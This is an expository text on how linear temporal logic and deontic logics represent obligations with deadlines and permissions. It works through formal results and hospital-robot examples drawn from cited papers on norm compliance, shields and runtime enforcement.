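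Dignum and colleagues discuss three positions on a deadline that never arrives. The first, the reading with W, treats the obligation as void because the moment for checking compliance never comes. The second, the reading with U, requires the agent to comply at some point anyway. The third denies that an obligation exists unless its deadline will eventually arrive. The choice between W and U then doesn't matter, because the two formulas agree on every trace on which e occurs.

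*Proving Regulatory Compliance* uses a stricter definition of an achievement obligation (2021), which requires the content to hold at some point after the trigger, with no deadline occurring before that point. If the process ends before the obligation is fulfilled, the obligation counts as violated even if the deadline event has not occurred. This definition is easier to apply to a business process than to a robot that runs indefinitely, because the end of the process acts as a final deadline.

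The sentence "deliver the medicine before the operation" fits both formulas, so the right choice depends on what the deadline is for. If the patient needs the medicine only because of the operation, the robot has no reason to deliver it once the surgeon cancels the operation, so the formula with W is right. If the patient needs the medicine anyway and the operation only sets the latest acceptable time, the formula with U is right.

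If the operation begins in the first state, the deadline arrives immediately, but both formulas still count a delivery in that state as compliance. Dignum and colleagues, however, assume that an agent needs one step to bring anything about, so under their definitions an agent whose deadline has already arrived can't avoid a violation.

### What deontic logics of deadlines add

A compliance formula separates good traces from bad ones, but it doesn't express whether a duty is in force now, who has it, or which of several duties a given act discharges. Deontic logics of deadlines are meant to express these things.

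Dignum and colleagues write O(p ≤ e) for an agent's duty to bring about p before e. They define it in CTL, a temporal logic with formulas about all or some of a state's possible futures, and add a proposition that marks a violation by the agent. In their simpler definition, the duty exists if, in every possible future, a violation is marked whenever e arrives and the agent has not yet brought about p.

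Under this definition, if the robot is certain to recharge before the end of its shift, it has a duty to recharge merely because it is going to. No future contains a missed deadline, so the condition is trivially true. Dignum and colleagues trace this fault to a missing half of the definition. The definition says that non-compliance leads to a violation, but not that violations come only from non-compliance.

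Their revised definition requires the deadline to arrive on every future and rules out any violation before it. If the agent has not acted by the deadline, the violation mark appears then and stays forever; otherwise it never appears. The fact that the robot is certain to recharge no longer creates a duty by itself, because the definition also constrains the violation mark on futures where the robot complies. However, a violation can never be redeemed, which they admit fits poorly with the usual practice of letting people make amends.

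Their logic also records who does the work. If a researcher has promised to write a paper's introduction and a co-author writes it instead, the introduction exists, but it's debatable whether the researcher has kept the promise. An LTL formula can distinguish this case from one where the researcher writes the introduction only if the state labels record who wrote it.

Repeated duties raise a further problem. Let q mean "a month's rent falls due" and p "the tenant pays a month's rent". A tenant who misses six months and then pays one month's rent satisfies G(q → F p), because a payment follows each of the six due dates. Dignum and colleagues consider giving every obligation its own identifier, so that each month's rent has its own violation. But this would hide real conflicts. If an employee must pay a conference fee and a later budget rule forbids paying any, the two norms would have unrelated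 violations and so would be consistent in the logic.

Rent is also a problem for the definition in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), under which a duty exists only if no new violation of the norm will occur before the deadline. Someone who signs a lease therefore does not yet have a duty to pay June's rent, because an earlier month's rent may go unpaid first.

*Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) addresses the same subject as *Meeting the Deadline*. *A State/Event Temporal Deontic Logic* (Brunel, Bodeveix and Filali, 2006) defines a dedicated operator for obligations with deadlines in a logic of both states and events. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines by whether the obligation is to maintain a condition or achieve one, whether a sanction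 follows, and whether the obligation persists after the deadline.

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, include obligations in the states. A state that contains both the obligation that p and the fact that p is false represents a violation. A template they call a repeater controls how an obligation carries over from one state to the next. Each state therefore shows which obligations are in force, whereas the labels of an ordinary trace show only what has happened.

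### Rescue on the bridge

Dargasz's package-carrying robot shows what the distinction means for a learning agent. The robot has to cross a bridge where people walk about and sometimes fall into the river. They can't get out by themselves, and in the main version of the scenario they drown after a short time unless the robot rescues them.

Dargasz first expresses the robot's duties as constraints on its training. One cost function is 1 whenever the robot pushes someone into the water, another is 1 whenever someone drowns, and both are 0 otherwise. The total of each cost is limited. If both limits are 0, the robot may never push anyone or let anyone drown. This can leave it with no acceptable action if it can reach the drowning person only by pushing someone else aside. Raising the limit for drowning to 1 gives priority to not pushing.

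"Nobody drowns" is a safety property, since a drowning happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. The duty to rescue someone who will otherwise drown is thus an achievement obligation with a deadline, which depends on how long the person's strength lasts. It is still a safety property even though the robot has to drop one task and take up another, which is why Dargasz doubts that it is natural to call the duty a constraint.

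Enforcing the constraint still requires looking ahead. Suppose the person can stay afloat for five more moves and the robot needs five moves to reach them. If the robot makes one move in the wrong direction, the person will drown, although the bad prefix isn't complete until they do. A shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the robot takes them, therefore needs a model of how the river and the robot behave in addition to the formula.

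In Dargasz's other version, people who fall in are stranded but will never drown. With s for "someone falls in" and a for "they are back ashore", the duty is G(s → F a), a liveness property. A shield for this formula would never block anything, because the rescue would still be possible after every move. The robot could therefore put it off forever. Dargasz concludes that safety constraints alone cannot enforce this duty and that the robot needs additional methods.

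That is right if the constraint must allow every compliant trace, but a stricter constraint can enforce the duty. If the designer requires a rescue within a hundred moves, and the robot can always manage that, then every trace that satisfies the constraint also satisfies G(s → F a). The requirement adds a deadline that the original duty did not contain, so a rescue on move 101 would break the constraint even though it fulfils the duty.

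An obligation with a deadline may even be closer to what people mean. Few people would accept that a robot that leaves a person in the river for ten years is still complying with its duty to help. If so, the stranded person's claim also has a deadline, though a vague one, and F a is a simplification that avoids choosing a number.

### Rules with "within" and "otherwise"

Some recent rule languages make the designer choose the number. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives nine rules for a humanoid robot that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the robot's sensors while the robot works and sends it new tasks when a rule applies.

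In this language, an action can carry the clause AFTER, which delays it, or WITHIN … OTHERWISE, which sets a deadline and names a fallback. During training sessions, if the patient is not exercising, the robot must show the next exercise after one minute. At mealtimes, if the patient is asleep, the robot must gently wake them within five minutes or otherwise alert a nurse. Further clauses override this rule. If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot must not wake them but must inform the nurse, and if there is a risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it must alert the nurse.

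The AFTER clause creates a delayed punctual obligation, which is a safety property. The class of the WITHIN clause depends on the fallback. Let s mean "the patient is asleep at mealtime", v "the robot wakes the patient" and n "the robot alerts the nurse". If each step lasts a minute and the robot must alert the nurse as soon as the time runs out, the rule is

G(s → (v ∨ X v ∨ … ∨ X⁵ v ∨ X⁶ n))

This is a safety property, because after seven states without the required action, the robot has permanently broken the rule. But the grammar has no separate deadline for the fallback. If "otherwise" meant only that the robot must eventually alert the nurse, X⁶ n would become X⁶ F n. The rule would then be a liveness property despite the five-minute limit, because the robot could always still alert the nurse.

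De Sanctis and colleagues' system suggests the prompt reading, because the robot's scheduler puts a task sent by the enforcer ahead of whatever it had planned. A designer who wants the rule to be a safety property in any implementation would still do better to also set a time limit for the fallback.

### Another meaning of "obligation"

In temporal logic, "obligation property" is also a technical term that has nothing to do with duty. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli introduced it in a hierarchy that classifies properties by which finite beginnings of a trace pass some test. De Giacomo and colleagues define the classes as follows. In the examples, q is an order for medicine and d is a delivery.

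| Class | Condition on the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | every beginning passes the test | G ¬w |
| Guarantee | at least one beginning passes | F d |
| Obligation | a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties | G ¬w ∧ F d |
| Recurrence | infinitely many beginnings pass | G F d |
| Persistence | all but finitely many beginnings pass | F G c |
| Reactivity | a Boolean combination of recurrence and persistence properties | G F q → G F d |

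A Boolean combination joins properties with "and", "or" and "not". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) gives the example F a ∧ G b, which has the same form as the one in the table. F d, G F d and F G c are all liveness properties, but each belongs to a different class of the hierarchy, so liveness is not itself a level.

When a formula is written so that "not" applies only to atomic facts, its temporal operators can also show that it belongs to one of the lower classes. It expresses a safety property if the only temporal operators are X, G and W, and a guarantee property if they are X, F and U. Chang, Manna and Pnueli proved that every LTL property in each class has a formula of the matching form, a result that *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) uses as its starting point. A formula that fails the test may still belong to the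 class, because it may be equivalent to one that passes.

The technical term "obligation property" only partly matches the everyday meaning of "obligation". "Never enter the ward", G ¬w, is a prohibition, but it is also an obligation property, because that class contains all Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, including every safety property on its own. "Deliver the medicine after every order", G(q → F d), is an obligation in the everyday sense but not an obligation property. If there is an order in every state, the formula is equivalent to G F d, and De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of that kind as their example of a property outside the class. G(q → F d) is a recurrence property, since it is true exactly when infinitely many prefixes of the trace end with no order outstanding.

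The class matters in practice because it is common and easy to compute with. De Giacomo and colleagues classify 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known collection of specifications as obligation properties. Their method for constructing controllers takes linear time once it has turned the formula into an automaton. A hospital could use this method for a robot that must stay out of the ward and make one delivery, but not for one that must eventually answer every call, unless the hospital gives each call a deadline.

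## Why can no linear temporal formula state a permission?

A permission such as "the robot may use the lift" excludes no trace, so a formula that is true of exactly the compliant traces must be true of every trace. An LTL formula could state a permission more informatively only if it did something other than separate compliant traces from violating ones.

### The candidate formulas

Here l means "the robot is in the lift". As before, c stands for the corridor and d for the delivery, and the last letter repeats forever. The obvious candidate is F l, and the other candidates in the table are attempts to repair it.

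| Candidate | True of a trace when | Innocent trace that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| F l | the robot rides at some time | c, c, d, c, … |
| X l | the robot rides at the next step | c, c, l, c, … |
| G F l | the robot keeps riding forever | c, l, d, c, … |
| F l ∧ F ¬l | the robot rides at some time and is elsewhere at some time | c, c, d, c, … |
| l ∨ ¬l | in every case | none |

F l means that the robot will eventually ride the lift. If the robot delivers the medicine without the lift, F l is false, even though the robot had permission to ride throughout and broke no rule. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reject F as a way to state a permission because an act can be permitted without ever happening.

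F l can also be true when the robot has no permission to ride the lift. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from the lift and the robot rides anyway. F l is then true, so if F l stated a permission, riding the lift would be enough to make the ride permitted. The same holds for any prohibited act p, because p → F p is true of every trace.

Translations are even less accurate for permissions that depend on other permissions. Suppose the robot may use the lift if the porter may, and let m mean "the porter is in the lift". The translation F m → F l means that if the porter ever rides, the robot will ride too. If the porter has permission but always takes the stairs, the formula is true whether or not the robot has permission. Alechina and colleagues raise the same objection to a rule of this form in a fictional privacy statute.

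The last candidate, l ∨ ¬l, is true of every trace, so it correctly counts none as a violation. But so is w ∨ ¬w, about the isolation ward, which makes the two formulas equivalent. Permission to use the lift, permission to enter the ward and the absence of any norm would all have the same translation. The property it defines is the set of all traces, which is trivially both safety and liveness, and a monitor could certify compliance before the robot had moved. Adding l ∨ ¬l to a rulebook also changes nothing. If the hospital bans machines from the lifts but exempts the delivery robot, G ¬l ∧ (l ∨ ¬l) is equivalent to G ¬l, so the exemption is lost.

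No LTL formula can state a permission, because every formula is either false of some trace or true of all traces. If it is false of some trace, that trace would violate the permission, but a permission cannot be violated. If it is true of all traces, it is equivalent to the tautology l ∨ ¬l.

Even if a permission formula doesn't have to describe violations, it cannot be true of a trace exactly when the permission is in force. The trace c, c, d, c, … can occur both in a hospital that allows the lift and in one that bans it. The formula would have to be true of this trace in the first hospital and false of it in the second, but an LTL formula has only one truth value for each trace. A designer could get round this by adding a label that means "the robot may use the lift now", but someone would then have to work out from the rules which states get the label, and LTL would not help with that.

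### Why F looked right

In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori uses F for permission. The norms he wants to formalize are prohibitions, which he translates with G. Since P is the dual of O and F is the dual of G, P then has to become F. He expects odd results, but he considers F the natural choice for anyone who defines permission as the absence of a contrary obligation. He sees the alternative as admitting that LTL does not support permissions.

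The resemblance goes back to the beginnings of the field. According to *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024), von Wright started from an analogy between norms and the notions of necessity and possibility. In each of the pairs obligation and permission, necessity and possibility, and "always" and "eventually", the first term means that something holds in all cases and the second that it holds in some. Any such pair obeys the duality law, whatever the cases are, so obeying the law is weak evidence that two pairs mean the same thing.

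| Law for norms | Valid? | Law for time | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P p is ¬O ¬p | yes | F p is ¬G ¬p | yes |
| O p → P p | yes | G p → F p | yes |
| O p → p | no | G p → p | yes |
| p → P p | no | p → F p | yes |

The analogy fails in the last two rows. The present moment is always one of the moments that G and F range over, but the actual course of events need not be one of the acceptable ones. O ¬w ∧ w, "the robot must not be in the ward and is there", describes an ordinary violation, but its translation G ¬w ∧ w is a contradiction. Governatori encountered this problem when he tried to write a duty that arises from a violation, because the condition for the duty could never be true. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports a related objection that, since a contradiction implies everything, this translation allows an agent that has broken one rule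 to do anything.

Suppose the hospital accepts exactly two histories for the robot:

| Acceptable history | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | c | l | d | c |
| B | c | c | d | c |

F l (the robot eventually rides the lift) is true of history A and false of history B, because its truth depends only on the states within a single history. Riding the lift is permitted because A is one of the acceptable histories, and it remains permitted if the robot follows B. Delivering the medicine is obligatory because it happens in both histories. O and P range over acceptable histories, while G and F range over the moments of one history, so nothing within B can show that A was also open to the robot.

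Translating permission as F also makes it indistinguishable from an achievement obligation, which the same translation writes as F. "The robot must deliver the medicine" and "the robot may deliver the medicine" both become F d. Defining permission as the dual of the achievement obligation is no better. If O is F, then P p is ¬F ¬p, which is G p, so permission to recharge would mean recharging forever. The law O p → P p would become F p → G p, which is false of any robot that recharges once and then goes back to work.

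### Two systems that no formula can separate in the right direction

The argument so far covers formulas judged on one trace at a time. A formula judged on the whole system can't express the permission either, even though a system has many traces and one of them may contain the lift ride. Two small systems show why.

- In system 1, the robot starts in the corridor and at every step can either be in the lift or be in the corridor. Its traces are all the sequences of c and l that begin with c.
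- In system 2, the lift door is locked. The only trace is c, c, c, ….

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. Suppose a formula ψ means "the lift is available to the robot".

1. The lift is available in system 1, so ψ is true of system 1.
2. Every trace of system 1 therefore satisfies ψ, including c, c, c, ….
3. This is the only trace of system 2, so ψ is true of system 2 as well.
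4. But the lift is not available in system 2, so ψ does not mean what it was supposed to mean.

The argument works for any two systems where every trace of one is also a trace of the other. Removing traces from a system cannot make a true LTL formula false, but it can take away an option. In a comparison of temporal logics, *Model-Checking* (Kfoury, 2018) gives the general result that LTL is "incapable of expressing possibility properties".

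The robot may be able to enter the isolation ward without being permitted to, but the same argument applies to permission if we compare rulebooks instead of systems. Suppose one rulebook has no rule about the lift and a stricter one adds only a ban on riding it. A rulebook permits riding the lift if at least one compliant trace contains a ride. Every trace that complies with the stricter rulebook also complies with the lenient one, so any LTL formula true of all the lenient rulebook's compliant traces is also true of all the stricter one's. No such formula can mean that riding the lift is permitted, because the stricter rulebook forbids it. In the extreme case, a contradictory rulebook has no compliant traces, so every LTL formula is vacuously true of all of them, yet the rulebook permits nothing.

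An engineer can still use LTL to discover an option indirectly. Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, points out that a path satisfying a formula exists exactly when the system fails to satisfy the negation. To find out whether the lift is available, the engineer can check whether the system violates G ¬l. System 1 does, and the model checker returns a trace with a lift ride as the counterexample. But the failed check doesn't give the engineer a formula that system 1 satisfies. The negation of G ¬l is F l, and system 1 fails to satisfy that too, because the robot can stay in the corridor forever. The engineer therefore can't add "the lift is available" to a list of LTL requirements.

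Checking for failure also works only for simple possibilities. *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) reproduces a textbook example with two vending machines. After a customer pays, one machine keeps both soda and beer possible until it serves one of them. The other blocks one of its two buttons at random right after the payment, so only one drink is still possible when the customer presses a button. Both machines produce the same traces, in which payments alternate with a soda or a beer, so they satisfy and fail the same LTL formulas. Yet only the first machine keeps beer possible at every moment before it serves.

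Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a whole set of traces a hyperproperty, and "at least one trace contains a lift ride" is one. The two vending machines have the same set of traces, so no hyperproperty can distinguish them. They differ in where the traces branch, and branching-time logics can express this difference because they quantify over the possible futures of each state.

### The theorem of Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni

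Neufeld and colleagues reach a related limit by starting from obligation. They write O(p|q) for "p is obligatory when q is true". A trace complies with O(p|q) if it has no state in which q is true and p is false. Their Theorem 1 concerns a hypothetical LTL operator, here written Ob(p, q), that is supposed to meet two requirements:

- **Meaning:** Ob(p, q) directly represents the statement "p is obligatory when q".
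- **Compliance:** Ob(p, q) is true of a trace exactly when the trace complies with O(p|q).

The theorem is that no operator meets both, provided that some trace complies with some obligation. Neufeld defends this proviso on the ground that anyone who imposes obligations on an agent presumably wants it to be able to comply with at least one. For an example, let q mean "the fire alarm is sounding" and p "the robot is out of the lift", and take the trace on which the robot stays in the corridor forever. The proof assumes that the operator exists and derives a contradiction:

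1. The trace complies with O(p|q), because the robot is never in the lift.
2. By the compliance requirement, Ob(p, q) is true of the trace.
3. By the meaning requirement, ¬Ob(p, q) represents "p is not obligatory when q", which is to say that the robot may be in the lift during an alarm.
4. This is a permission. No trace can violate it, so the corridor trace complies with it.
5. Since compliance and truth are supposed to match, ¬Ob(p, q) is true of the trace.
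6. Ob(p, q) and its negation are now both true of the same trace, which is impossible.

The problem with l ∨ ¬l also affects obligations. If every permission is a formula true of all traces, and an obligation is the negation of a permission, then no trace satisfies any obligation.

Step 5 is the weak point because it applies the compliance requirement to the negation of an obligation, while the requirement as Neufeld and colleagues word it covers only obligations. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that truth and compliance also match for negated formulas. Someone who rejects this assumption can avoid the contradiction and keep G(q → p), an operator that satisfies the compliance requirement as worded.

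That operator still fails the meaning requirement. The negation of G(q → p) is F(q ∧ ¬p), which is true when the robot is in the lift during an alarm at some time. If this formula meant "the robot has no duty to stay out of the lift during an alarm", the robot would end its duty by violating it. So the conclusion holds without step 5, but it then depends on what "not obligatory" means rather than on a formal contradiction.

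One could instead keep the meaning requirement and give up the compliance requirement. The operator would then be true whenever the duty is in force, whether or not the robot fulfils it. This would be of little use for training, because the robot could make the formula true while violating the norm. Neufeld and colleagues want formulas that existing training methods can use, so they keep the compliance requirement and give up the meaning requirement.

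One explanation is that a norm's truth differs from compliance with it. "The robot must stay out of the lift during an alarm" and "the robot may be in the lift during an alarm" cannot both be true. Yet a robot that stays in the corridor complies with both, since a permission cannot be violated. A logic in which each formula is either true or false of a trace cannot capture this difference if truth has to stand for compliance.

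The proof assumes only that each formula is true or false of a trace and that negation reverses its truth value. It uses no temporal operators, so adding past operators to LTL would not help. The same contradiction would arise in a richer logic if its users equated truth with compliance. Only the argument from the two systems depends on linear time.

### Explicit and implicit representation

Neufeld and colleagues call an operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that" an explicit representation of norms, and a compliance formula an implicit one. Theorem 1 rules out only the explicit kind. A formula can still describe compliant traces, as G(q → p) correctly does for the fire alarm rule.

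The distinction also resolves much of the dispute over whether LTL can represent norms at all. Governatori argued that LTL might not be suitable, because a formalism for real laws has to treat permissions as seriously as obligations. Alechina, Logan and Dastani reply, in a chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics, 2018), that LTL can define the set of runs that obey a norm or the set that violate it. Neufeld attributes the disagreement to different ideas of what representing a norm means. Governatori wants to write norms as rules, while his critics are content to describe the behaviour that complies with them.

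Governatori had anticipated the second approach and thought it useless. Before writing the formula, people would have to work out which norms apply when and which paths violate them. If they derived the formula from the system's own compliant paths, the system would also always pass the check, so the result would be uninformative.

The second complaint does not apply if the formula comes from the rulebook instead of the system. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that derives such a formula. For every combination of atomic facts, it uses a theorem prover for a deontic logic to find which obligations hold in a state with those facts. If any of them is unfulfilled, the algorithm adds the combination to a list of bad states. The resulting formula requires the agent never to enter a state on the list.

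Neufeld works through a small case with two facts, "the lights are on" and "the room is empty". The rules are that someone must save electricity when the room is empty, and that having the lights off counts as saving electricity. Of the four combinations, only an empty room with the lights on breaks the rules, so the output is

G ¬(on ∧ empty)

An agent that leaves the lights on in an empty room fails this test, so the test is informative. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, reaching 1,024 with ten facts. The algorithm has to run only once, before training.

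Governatori's first complaint has more force. A program now does the work that people did, but the reasoning about which norms apply still happens in the deontic logic, before any LTL formula exists. Permissions are used at that stage too, since an exception can keep a state off the list of bad states, but the finished formula doesn't record them. A reader of the formula can tell that the robot violates nothing by taking the lift, but not whether the hospital gave it permission or never made a rule about lifts.

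## What can represent a permission instead?

No trace can violate a permission, but permissions still affect which traces violate other norms. If a hospital bans machines from its lifts but exempts a robot carrying medicine, the exemption determines whether a ride breaks the ban. A designer can therefore represent the permission by writing the exemption into the formula for the ban. Other options are to use a logic that refers to several possible futures, test whether the act can occur without breaking any rule, forbid every act that lacks a permission, or treat the permission as someone else's duty.

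### Exceptions

Let b mean "the robot has medicine on board". Without the exemption, the ban is G ¬l. With it, the ban becomes

G(¬b → ¬l)

so the robot has to stay out of the lift only when it has no medicine on board. The permission is now a condition of the prohibition. Like other conditional prohibitions, the result is still a safety property. Alechina and colleagues treat a court's authorization the same way, as an exception to a ban on collecting personal information.

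Gorin, Mera and Schapachnik (2011), in *A Software Tool for Legal Drafting*, partly automate this step. Their program, FormaLex, translates draft rules into LTL and searches them for incoherences. If the user marks a permission as an exception, FormaLex changes the prohibition it affects. For example, a ban on killing and a permission to kill in self-defence become a single ban on killing except in self-defence. FormaLex can do this by itself in simple cases, but users have to edit harder ones by hand.

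Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, work with real regulations, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for blood banks. Two of the rules, in shortened form, are:

1. A blood bank must test every donation for hepatitis B, except as rule 2 specifies.
2. A blood bank need not test donations of source plasma for hepatitis B.

Rule 2 is a permission not to test. Together the two rules imply an obligation:

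3. A blood bank must test every donation that is not source plasma for hepatitis B.

For each donation, let n mean "the bank holds the donation", s "it is source plasma" and t "the bank has tested it". Rule 3 is then G((n ∧ ¬s) → F t). This is a liveness property, as rule 1 would be without its exception. Dinesh and colleagues illustrate the rules with a short log:

| Step | Donation 1 (source plasma) | Donation 2 (not source plasma) |
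|---|---|---|
| 1 | arrives | |
| 2 | untested | arrives |
| 3 | tested | untested |

The bank has tested the donation it was permitted to leave untested, but has not tested the other one. The unnecessary test breaks no rule, because runs "vacuously conform to permissions", but the missing test breaks rule 3 if the log ends here.

Merging rules in this way becomes difficult when they refer to one another. A fourth rule requires the bank to use a screening test kit when it tests for hepatitis B. Dinesh and colleagues read this as applying only where rule 1 requires a test, so the bank may use some other test on source plasma. The merged rule must therefore mention donations, source plasma, tests and kits. In the full regulations, rule 1 has six exceptions, which have their own qualifications, and one rule can be an exception to several others. As a result, the merged obligation can be exponentially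 larger than the original rules. For example, if every rule in a chain cites the next one twice, writing out a chain of twenty citations produces more than a million copies of the last rule.

Dinesh and colleagues instead keep the rules separate and let them refer to each other. Their version of rule 1 requires a test unless "no test" follows from rule 2. The checking program goes through the log and attaches the note "no test, by rule 2" to every donation of source plasma. Donation 1 keeps this note even after the bank tests it, because the note records what rule 2 permits, not what the bank does. References can also be circular. A rule that requires something exactly when that same rule does not require it can be neither true nor false, so the logic has a third value, "undetermined".

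To save time, the program replaces each reference with a test of whether the cited rule's condition holds. For rules 1 and 2, this gives rule 3 again. In longer chains, the test points to the cited rule's condition without copying it, which avoids the exponential growth. The replacement is valid only if applying the cited rule once is enough to settle the reference, as it was in the regulations that Dinesh and colleagues examined. They tried the method on twelve sentences (seven obligations and five permissions). Replacing the references took 26 seconds, and checking 10,000 artificial donations took about 17 minutes. The checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of donations, but twelve sentences are too few to show how the method would perform on a whole legal code.

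Writing a permission as an exception preserves its effect on compliance but no longer records it as a separate permission. A regulator who had written rule 3 from the start would have the same formula without having granted a permission. This matters when the law changes. If the regulator repeals rule 2, banks must test source plasma again, but rule 3 contains no separate permission that can be removed. Gorin and colleagues make the same point about taxes. If a national law sets a tax at $20 and overrides a regional law that sets it at $10, a specification with only the $20 tax is correct until someone repeals the national law and the regional one applies again.

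A permission can't be represented as an exception if there is no contrary norm. For example, if a hospital has no rule about lifts, permitting a robot to ride them changes no formula. If the hospital later bans machines from the lifts, someone has to remember the permission and write it into the ban as an exception.

An exception whose condition concerns the future can also change the class of a norm. Suppose the robot may enter the isolation ward if it disinfects itself at some later time. With f for "the robot disinfects itself", the ban G ¬w becomes G(w → F f). This is a liveness property, so a monitor that could report every breach of the original ban can't report any breach of the new one.

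In LTL, an exception applies whenever its condition is true. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) make the exception depend on what the agent can infer. Their example is a rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. The obligation applies unless the agent can infer that it is night, so a man who prays without knowing the time ought to wear them. This is useful for an agent with poor sensors, but the agent may follow a rule when it is actually exempt.

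### What is possible and what is permitted

Computation tree logic (CTL) can express that an option is open. It combines each temporal operator with A, "on every path", or E, "on some path". The formula

AG(b → EX l)

means that in every reachable state where the robot has medicine on board, it can be in the lift at the next step. A robot that always takes the stairs can still satisfy this formula, provided that it could have taken the lift. If the lift door is locked, the formula is false. CTL can therefore distinguish the two systems that no LTL formula could separate in the right direction.

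However, the formula expresses ability, and ability can come apart from permission in both directions:

| | Possible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | ride a working lift | ride a lift that has broken down |
| Forbidden | enter an unlocked isolation ward | enter a locked isolation ward |

EX is true of both acts in the "possible" column and false of both in the "impossible" column. If EX stood for permission, locking the ward would forbid entry and leaving the door open would permit it.

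A logic can separate the two notions by marking which possible actions are allowed. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) does this in a logic of agency, where "STIT" stands for "sees to it that". At each point in a branching history, an agent has a set of possible actions, at least one of which is allowed. The agent ought to see to it that p if p is true whichever allowed action it takes. "May" is the dual of "ought", so p is permitted if it is true in at least one possible continuation that starts with an allowed action. The logic can therefore represent the robot as able to enter the unlocked ward but not permitted to.

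The broken lift is still a problem because the allowed actions are a subset of the possible ones, so the robot loses its permission to ride when the lift breaks down. This is reasonable if the logic is meant to help the robot choose its next move, but less reasonable as an account of the hospital's rules, since nobody has withdrawn the permission. Requiring that at least one action always be allowed also excludes rulebooks that forbid everything the agent can do.

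Another approach is to have one operator for ability and another for ability within the rules. *Big, but not unruly* (2014) describes a logic for groups of agents with both. The first operator means that a group has a joint strategy that guarantees a result, and the second means that it has a strategy for achieving the result if all its members comply with a given set of norms. If two robots can clear a corridor only by pushing a bed into the isolation ward, and the norms forbid that, the first operator is true of clearing the corridor and the second is false.

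"May" can also refer to the authority to change norms, which is distinct from both ability and the absence of a prohibition. A nurse who "may give the all-clear" can change what the robot is permitted to do, which the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a power. Rong and Ding approximate a power as the ability to act now so that different norms apply at the next step. For example, someone with an offer to buy a phone can create duties for both sides by accepting it. Rong and Ding acknowledge that this treats legal power as physical ability, which Hohfeld kept separate. Under their formula, a nurse who can't reach the computer temporarily lacks the power to give the all-clear, even though the hospital has not withdrawn her authority.

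### Looking for a compliant trace

A designer can also ask whether the rules leave room for the act. Let ψ be the compliance formula for all the hospital's norms. Riding the lift is permitted, on this approach, if at least one trace of the system satisfies

ψ ∧ F l

This follows the standard definition of permission as truth in some acceptable world, where the acceptable worlds are the compliant traces. A model checker can run the test by looking for a counterexample to ψ → G ¬l, as in the earlier check of G ¬l.

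The result depends on which traces the designer searches. In a search of only the system's own traces, a ride in the broken lift counts as not permitted, because no trace contains one. In a search of all conceivable traces, only the rules matter, and the ride counts as permitted even though it is impossible. Running both searches can therefore distinguish a missing permission from a broken lift.

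*On the Logic of Normative Systems* (2007), by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, builds a similar idea into the language. Normative temporal logic replaces CTL's A and E with Oₙ and Pₙ, where n names a normative system, a set of forbidden transitions. Pₙ F l means that on some path without forbidden transitions, the robot rides the lift. If ψ only excludes the forbidden transitions, this formula is true in the starting state exactly when the search for a compliant trace succeeds.

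Pₙ is part of the language, so it can occur inside longer formulas. For example, Oₙ G Pₙ F l means that as long as the robot obeys the rules, it always has a compliant way to ride the lift. The index also makes it possible to compare rulebooks, since Pₙ F l can be true under one hospital's rules and false under another's.

The search with ψ can handle some norms that a list of forbidden transitions can't. Suppose the robot must eventually deliver the medicine, and at each step before the delivery it can wait or deliver. The only trace that violates F d is the one on which it waits forever. Forbidding the wait would exclude this trace, but also every trace on which the robot waits and then delivers. An open-ended obligation therefore has to remain in the compliance formula.

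Such obligations give some odd permissions. Each further minute of waiting is permitted, since a delivery can still follow, but waiting forever is not.

F l also doesn't specify when the ride happens. If the hospital allows robots in the lifts only at night, the search succeeds, but that doesn't mean the robot may ride at noon. To find out whether it may ride now, the designer has to look for a compliant trace that begins with everything that has happened so far and continues with a ride. Two actions can also be permitted separately but not together. If the robot may use either of two charging points but not both in one shift, the search succeeds for each of them and fails for the pair.

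This approach captures only weak permission, so an explicit permission and a gap in the rulebook give the same result. FormaLex uses explicit permissions to check the draft. Unless the user marks a permission as an exception, FormaLex treats it as a condition that the legal behaviours must satisfy. If such a permission allows something that the other rules forbid, FormaLex reports a coherence problem rather than letting the permission override the prohibition.

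### Licences

In the examples so far, an act is permitted unless a rule forbids it. Some systems use the opposite default and forbid any act that no rule permits. *Deontic Action Logics for Specification and Analysis of Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, 2009) gives the example of system closure, a technique that allows software to perform only explicitly permitted actions, so that errors have fewer ways to spread.

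Under this default, permissions determine a safety property of the form G(act → licensed). Suppose the robot may ride the lift when it has medicine on board or when a nurse has called it, with k for "a nurse has called the robot". The formula is

G(l → (b ∨ k))

With only the first permission, the formula would be G(l → b), which is equivalent to the exception formula G(¬b → ¬l). The two approaches give the same result for a single act, but an exception requires an existing ban, whereas the closed default supplies one for every act.

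Adding a permission therefore weakens the formula, while adding a prohibition strengthens the overall requirement. A designer can add a prohibition by joining another formula to the list with "and", but has to insert a permission into the existing formula as another alternative after the arrow.

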